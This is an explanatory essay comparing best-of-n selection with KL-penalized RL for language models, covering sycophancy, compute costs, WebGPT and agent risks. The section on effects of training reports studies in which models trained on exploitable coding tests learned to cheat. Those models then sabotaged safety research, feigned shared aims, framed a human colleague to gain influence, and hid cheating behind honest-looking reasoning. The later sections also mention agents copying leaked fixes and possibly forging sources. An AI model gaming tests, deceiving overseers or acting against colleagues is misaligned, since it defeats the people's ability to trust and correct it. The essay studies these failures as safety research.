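The commenters called these problems causal Goodhart and extremal Goodhart. In causal Goodhart, optimization raises the measure in a way that does not raise the goal, as when training moves only the mean of X. In extremal Goodhart, a correlation that holds for ordinary answers fails for extreme ones. Davidad thought extremal Goodhart would seldom matter for answers to people's questions, because he expected some answers to be both as useful and as highly approved as possible. Jenner doubted this was enough.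 If raters prefer simple answers because they feel surer judging them, and simple answers tend to be false, the most approved answers could still be bad.

Davidad's point doesn't settle the matter, because best-of-n depends on how common such answers are as well as on whether they exist. If most of the highest-scoring answers are false, best-of-n will mostly return false answers. Rohin Shah added that, if one insists on separating the two problems, filtering should suffer more from the extremal one. RL can reach a high score by changing how the model produces answers, but filtering has to draw more and more extreme answers.

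How much damage filtering does therefore depends on the score developers need. In Marks's first example, matching RL takes 27 samples. If C averaged 5 instead of 2, it would take roughly two billion.

### Experiments on sycophancy

Gao and colleagues found similar gold rewards for both methods at a given proxy reward, which seems to count against davidad's argument. Buck raised this result, although he doubted that either of them would consider such evidence very informative about the long term. Davidad replied that he was worried about the gap between what a person approves of and what a whole research group would conclude with unlimited time, which the experiment leaves out.

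Sycophancy, or agreeing with users even when they are wrong, allows a better test because people tend to approve of it and researchers can often check it against known facts. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) describes an RL run against a preference model with 52 billion parameters. The trained model became more likely to praise text that the user liked and to shift factual answers towards the user's beliefs, but how often it repeated a user's mistakes showed no clear trend. *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy* (Papadatos and Freedman, 2024) reports that best-of-n also increased biased feedback in that study.

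Shapira and colleagues tested whether reward model scores predict these changes. For each question containing a user's mistaken belief, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, and scored them with open reward models. On 30% to 40% of the questions, the agreeing answers had the higher average score. Best-of-n sampling from a Llama 3 model increased sycophancy on those questions and reduced it on the others, so selection made answers more or less truthful depending on which kind scored higher. Some of the difference in scores may reflect style, because the researchers used different instructions to produce the two sets of answers.

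A PPO-trained version of the same Llama model was more sycophantic than the original over all the questions combined. Shapira and colleagues did not compare PPO and best-of-n at the same proxy reward, so the result doesn't show which method causes more sycophancy for the same gain in that reward.

The result most favourable to davidad comes from a preliminary experiment by Papadatos and Freedman. They compared OpenChat-3.5 with Starling-LM, a version of it trained with RL against the reward model Starling-RM. Both models commented on 100 poems, and the researchers measured how much the tone changed when the user claimed to like or dislike the poem. Starling-LM was slightly more sycophantic than OpenChat-3.5. But when they used the same reward model to select the best of n OpenChat answers, sycophancy clearly fell as n grew, up to 32.

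If Starling-LM were close to the penalized optimum, we would usually expect it to move in the same direction as best-of-n. It moved in the opposite direction, which is weak evidence that training changed its behaviour in a way the reward does not explain. The evidence is weak because the increase under RL was marginal and the two methods may have reached very different scores. Stronger optimization could also reverse the direction, because it depends more on the tail of the score distribution.

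Selection did not always reduce sycophancy. With another reward model, UltraRM, the OpenChat responses chosen by best-of-n became more sycophantic as n grew. Papadatos and Freedman then trained a simple classifier to detect sycophancy from the reward model's internal activations and subtracted its output from the reward. Best-of-n with the corrected reward reduced sycophancy.

The reference model may also have lost some of the useful correlations before anyone optimizes it. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) measured sycophancy at successive training stages of open models and found that supervised fine-tuning generally increased it the most. In one test, training on preference pairs raised sycophancy by 7.2 percentage points in Tülu 3 and not at all in SmolLM3. This preference training used direct alignment methods rather than RL against a reward model, so the results don't show what PPO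 would do. But best-of-n usually starts from a fine-tuned model, so it can only preserve the correlations that remain after fine-tuning.

None of these sycophancy experiments compares selection and RL at equal proxy reward. A suitable test would train a policy with RL, choose n so that best-of-n has the same average proxy reward, and check both sets of answers against known facts. Adding the idealized RL that Aouad and colleagues used, which reweights a pool of samples, would show whether any loss of accuracy comes from the penalized objective or from training.

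### Diversity and length

RL can also reduce the variety among samples that makes later selection useful. *The Best of N Worlds* (2025) addresses a decline in best-of-n performance at large n after RL with rewards that a program can check. Suppose a model solves each problem in 20% of attempts. With 32 attempts per problem, it solves nearly all of them at least once. If RL then makes it solve half of the problems every time and the rest never, its success rate on a single attempt rises to 50%, but its success rate with 32 attempts falls to 50%. The paper proposes training directly for the best result among several samples, which still changes the model's weights but is meant to keep the benefit of selection.

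Best-of-n also reduces the variety of answers that users see, but the model can still produce the others. Training a model on the selected answers largely removes this difference between best-of-n and RL. *Back to Basics* (2024) compared several RL algorithms with RAFT, which fine-tunes a model on its highest-ranked samples. RAFT and most of the RL algorithms scored similarly on one measure of diversity. On another, diversity fell slightly for the methods that achieved higher rewards. The study did not test best-of-n without training, so it does not show how much variety selection alone would have kept.

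The closest comparison at equal performance comes from Gui and colleagues, who trained a model to imitate best-of-n. Its answer length changed much less than that of their baselines at similar win rates. They note that the estimated KL divergence captures such changes poorly, even though readers notice them at once. Imitating best-of-n also changed the model's weights, so training does not always cause such side effects.

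## What selection makes visible, what it costs and how far it reaches

A developer who uses best-of-n can store all the candidates for a prompt, their scores, and the answer that the user received. Best-of-n always returns the candidate with the highest score, so anyone with this log can check each choice and read the rejected answers. From 64 stored candidates, a developer can also calculate what best-of-8 would have returned on average, or rescore them with a new reward model and count how many choices change. If selection does harm, the developer can restore the reference model's ordinary behaviour by setting n to 1, either for every prompt or only for the kind that caused trouble.

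Developers can reverse RL too, if they keep the old weights. But restoring them discards the good changes along with the bad ones, and it is hard to trace a particular behaviour to the updates that caused it.

Best-of-n also leaves much hidden. The log records that one answer scored higher than another but not why, because the reward model is a neural network as hard to interpret as the policy. The log also doesn't record why the reference model wrote those candidates. If all 64 repeat the same false claim, the choice among them looks normal.

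Making answers easier to check can also change which ones get selected. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) had their system quote its sources so that people could judge its claims. They warn that this rewards references that labelers find convincing, even if those references don't fairly reflect the evidence.

### Effects of training on unrewarded behaviour

Training a model on coding questions can also change its answers to medical questions, whereas selecting among its coding answers leaves the medical answers unchanged. The best-known evidence that training can spread this way is a 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. According to the summary in *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026), models that learned to cheat on coding tasks with exploitable tests went on to sabotage safety research,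 reason about harmful goals and pretend to share their developers' aims. Researchers call this spread from a narrow training signal to broad misbehaviour emergent misalignment.

Two groups repeated the experiment with open models in 2026. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) of the UK AI Security Institute trained Olmo 3 and GPT-OSS models on programming problems whose tests a model could cheat, for example by ending the program before any test ran. In one setting, the prompt described the hacks and asked the model not to use them. In another, the researchers first trained the models on about 70,000 synthetic documents that described the hacks, then left the hacks out of the prompt.

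They then ran six evaluations unrelated to the coding tasks. In one, the model works as a trading assistant and can invent a rule violation by a human colleague so that the firm gives the AI a larger role. The table shows some of the most misaligned models.

| Model and source of knowledge about the hacks | KL penalty weight | Misaligned, average of six evaluations | Framed a colleague |
|---|---|---|---|
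| Olmo 7B, prompt | 0 | 4.0% | 18% |
| Olmo 7B, prompt | 0.02 | 4.3% | 18% |
| Olmo 32B, prompt | 0 | 6.4% | 27% |
| Olmo 7B, documents, run 1 | 0 | 12.8% | 65% |
| Olmo 7B, documents, run 2 | 0 | 10.0% | 39% |
| Olmo 32B, documents, run 1 | 0 | 6.3% | 25% |

Most models learned to cheat, but the wider misalignment was uneven. In the worst run, the trading scenario alone accounted for more than four fifths of the average. Training on the documents had already made Olmo 32B and the largest GPT-OSS model more misaligned before RL began. When Golechha and colleagues combined the documents with the prompt, the largest GPT-OSS model became less misaligned.

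Golechha and colleagues also varied the weight of the KL penalty from 0 to 0.1. Models learned to cheat sooner with a lighter penalty, and they showed more emergent misalignment without a penalty than with one. But penalized models more often wrote reasoning that appeared to solve the problem honestly and then cheated anyway, which would make the cheating harder to catch by monitoring the reasoning. The researchers compared only a few runs and make no general claim about the penalty. In the table, the two Olmo 7B models trained with the prompt are about equally misaligned with and without the penalty.

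Jose and Stastny give clearer evidence about the cause. They made the tests for 103 coding problems incorrect, described the available hacks in the prompt, and trained Llama-3.3-70B with GRPO, five times per condition. Misalignment rose as the models learned to cheat, but not in runs where they never learned to. The same training with the loopholes closed led to much less misalignment, so RL itself was not the problem. With a prompt stating that cheating was acceptable in this case, the model still cheated but became hardly more misaligned than models that never did, though Golechha and colleagues saw no clear benefit from such prompts.

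Jose and Stastny also tried to instil this attitude beforehand, by training on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as useful to developers. The model expressed the new view when questioned and defended it in debate. But after RL it was more misaligned than models not trained on the documents, scoring 0.37 to 0.55 compared with 0.25 to 0.36. This suggests that a change to the weights can pass every direct test and still alter how the model responds to later training.

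It is uncertain how far these findings apply to RLHF. *Countdown-Code* (2026) introduces a test environment for the same kind of cheating, but the environment leaves out learned reward models for ordinary text. The paper states that its setup isolates a single kind of exploit and that whether reward hacking generalizes beyond code is an open question.

Both replications compare RL runs with one another, not with best-of-n. Best-of-n with faulty tests would also favour cheating. If 1% of a model's attempts cheat and only those pass, best-of-64 returns a cheating program 47% of the time. But unlike RL, best-of-n would not change how the model behaves on other tasks.

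#### A KL penalty against wider misalignment

Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, tested whether a KL penalty also protects behaviour outside the training prompts. They used supervised fine-tuning to train a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters on subtly harmful answers in four fields, with and without a penalty of weight 0.1. They then asked it general questions and new questions from the same field.

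| Training data | Misaligned general answers, no penalty | With penalty | Misaligned answers in the field, no penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 4.0% | 0.4% | 51.6% | 25.7% |
| Legal | 25.3% | 2.2% | 22.7% | 8.7% |
| Medical | 19.8% | 1.6% | 51.7% | 35.8% |
| Security | 26.3% | 2.0% | 16.8% | 6.6% |

The penalty prevented at least 90% of the misalignment on general questions, even though training never computed the penalty on those questions. It also made the model learn less of what the data taught. Here that content was harmful, but in ordinary use learning it would be the purpose of the training. On arithmetic problems that swapped the meanings of the operators, the model reached 30% to 38% accuracy without the penalty and at most 1% with it. The penalty did no harm on questions in Faroese. In a small RL test on GSM8K, accuracy was 87.7% with the penalty and 90.7%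 without it.

Kaczér and colleagues got a better result by mixing in 5% ordinary instruction data, chosen because misaligned models assigned it much lower probability than the aligned model did. This cut the wider misalignment by 94% on average without impairing learning. Most of the figures come from single runs, and the training data were harmful by design. Still, the results show that a KL penalty can have value that comparing reward per nat would not reveal.

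### What sampling costs

For large n, the KL of best-of-n is about log n − 1, so reaching K nats takes about exp(K+1) samples.

| KL (nats) | Samples per prompt |
|---|---|
| 5 | 400 |
| 10 | 60,000 |
| 20 | 1.3 billion |
| 30 | 29 trillion |

If answers are 500 tokens long, a single reply at 10 nats requires generating 30 million tokens. The system can generate the candidates in parallel, so the user need not wait 60,000 times as long, but the total computation is the same. The system also has to score every candidate, and Huang and colleagues count both sampling and scoring in the computation that selection requires. Selection is infeasible at 30 nats, a distance that RL often reaches according to LawrenceC's comment on Buck's post.

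RL training takes a lot of computing once, whereas best-of-n sampling takes extra computing on every prompt. Suppose an RL run takes as much computing as generating 10 million answers. Best-of-16 generates 15 extra answers per prompt, so its total extra computing exceeds that of the RL run after about 670,000 prompts. Best-of-64 does so after about 160,000 prompts, and best-of-1,000 after about 10,000. A widely used product could pass any of these figures quickly, while a research group that needs a few thousand good answers might never reach them.

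With a fixed amount of compute for each answer, a developer can use a larger model or draw more samples. Nakano and colleagues found that some sampling was usually an efficient use of compute, but only up to a point. The efficient choices were best-of-4 for a model with 760 million parameters, best-of-16 for one with 13 billion and best-of-64 for one with 175 billion.

### The WebGPT comparison

WebGPT is an early case in which people judged answers from both best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. Nakano and colleagues fine-tuned the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on demonstrations of people researching questions on the web, and used the result as the reference model for both methods. Both also used the same reward model. Compared with the reference model's answers, people preferred the best-of-64 answers 68% of the time and the answers from the model trained with PPO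 and a KL penalty 58% of the time.

But each of the 64 attempts browsed the web separately, so the system could visit many more websites and judge with hindsight which had been useful, while the RL model had one attempt. OpenAI also gives the extra browsing as a possible reason for the result in its explainer, but adds that even best-of-4 brought a significant improvement.

Nakano and colleagues suggest other reasons. The comparisons used to train the reward model came mostly from the reference model and from best-of-n, so the reward model may have been harder for best-of-n to exploit than for RL. RL also needed tuning, as did the reference model. Tuning the reference model closed much of the gap the researchers had first seen between the two.

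WebGPT compared best-of-64 selection with RL without matching the two methods for KL or for compute per answer. In 2021, a system with 64 attempts gave better answers than an RL model with one, but the comparison doesn't show whether selection would have won if the RL model had been able to browse as widely.

### When selected answers become training data

Developers can avoid the extra computation of repeated sampling by training a model on the selected answers. They can then repeat the process with the new model. If the model perfectly imitates the selected answers in each round, the sample sizes multiply, as in Sessa and colleagues' repeated best-of-2. Three rounds of best-of-16 would then be equivalent to best-of-4,096.

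Each round also multiplies the limit on density ratios. The table extends the earlier example, in which the reference model gives dangerous medical advice once in 10,000 answers and the reward model always scores this advice highest.

| Rounds of best-of-16 | Largest possible density ratio | KL from the original model (nats) | Dangerous advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.01% |
| 1 | 16 | 1.8 | 0.16% |
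| 2 | 256 | 4.5 | 2.5% |
| 3 | 4,096 | 7.3 | 34% |

The change in each round looks modest when compared with the model that round started from. The three rounds need only 48 samples per training prompt, whereas best-of-4,096 would need 4,096 for every answer. Twelve rounds, or 192 samples per training prompt, would pass 30 nats of KL divergence. So once developers use selection in training, the number of samples required no longer keeps them from optimizing too far.

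Replacing the reward model between rounds does not change the limit on density ratios, but it makes it less likely that selection will favor the same error every round. Imperfect imitation is a more serious problem because a model trained on selected answers can also become more likely to produce other text, and then no such limit applies.

Sessa and colleagues present the repetition as an advantage because developers don't have to fix a large n in advance. Developers still have to decide when to stop, though, and they can't determine that from the proxy reward.

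### Agents that act before selection

When a chatbot writes 64 answers and returns one, the other 63 affect nobody. But when an agent sends emails or edits files, rejecting a run doesn't undo what it has already done. Suppose one run in 1,000 wrongly deletes data. With 64 runs on a live system, the chance that at least one does so is about 6%, even if the reward model always rejects such runs.

If an isolated copy of the system exists, running every candidate there solves this problem. The agent can then repeat the chosen run on the real system, provided that it still behaves like the copy. Or the agent can propose several actions at each step and carry out only the best. The reward model must then judge each action before seeing its results, and the limits on density ratios multiply across steps. Best-of-4 at each of 20 steps could make a particular sequence of actions about a trillion times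 as likely as it would be without selection.

RL moves most of the attempts into training, where developers can isolate them more easily, and the finished agent then needs only one run per task. This is safer only if training is actually isolated. WebGPT had access to the live web both in training and in use, although it could only send search queries and follow existing links. Nakano and colleagues considered that a similar system able to fill in forms might edit Wikipedia to create a reliable-looking source. RL would probably reinforce this even if it first happened by accident. Best-of-n could also pick the run with the forged source, and even if it rejected that run, the edit would remain. The researchers judged the risk from WebGPT itself to be very low, but argued that more capable models should have to meet a higher standard of proof before they get web access, even in training.

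Developers of coding agents now put much of their effort into the environment. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) reports that agents asked to repair a program repeatedly found the published fix and copied it. The developers removed leaked solutions and restricted network access, then had a second agent look for remaining exploits. They repeated this process until it found none. The same precautions would help best-of-n, because a copied fix passes the tests whether they are used to train the agent or to select among its samples. A more capable agent might still find exploits that the second agent missed.

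### When to select and when to train

Selection is a sensible default when the reference model already gives good answers fairly often, a reliable reward model can identify them, and rejected candidates do no harm. Few samples are then needed. If one answer in ten is good, 29 samples give a 95% chance of including at least one good answer. Selection also removes common faults with few samples. If a fifth of answers have a fault and the reward model always ranks them last, best-of-4 returns a faulty answer only when all four candidates have the fault, which happens 0.16% of the time.

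If only one answer in 1,000 is good, the same 95% chance of finding one takes about 3,000 samples, and training becomes more practical. In Kaczér and colleagues' Faroese test, the original model gave no exactly correct answers in ten samples per question, so even a perfect judge would have had nothing to select. After supervised fine-tuning, 41.6% of answers were correct, though part of the gain may be in their format, because the test counted only exact matches. RL alone would have struggled too, since it can reinforce only what the model sometimes produces. But it has an advantage over selection when some prompts are easier than others, because what the model learns on the easy ones can help it with the rest.

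Training is also necessary when developers can check answers in advance but not at the time of use. A user with a new mathematics problem has no known solution to compare answers with, so best-of-n would have to rely on a learned judge, which makes errors. RL uses known solutions, such as those in GSM8K, only during training. Users asking for code can sometimes supply tests, which makes best-of-n much more attractive.

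Developers can also train a model with RL and then select among its answers, but in the WebGPT experiments this brought little improvement over selection alone. Nakano and colleagues suggest that RL had made the samples less varied, and that both steps exploited the same reward model. Selecting with a separately trained reward model might filter out some of the errors that training had rewarded, but probably fewer if both reward models learned from similar comparisons.
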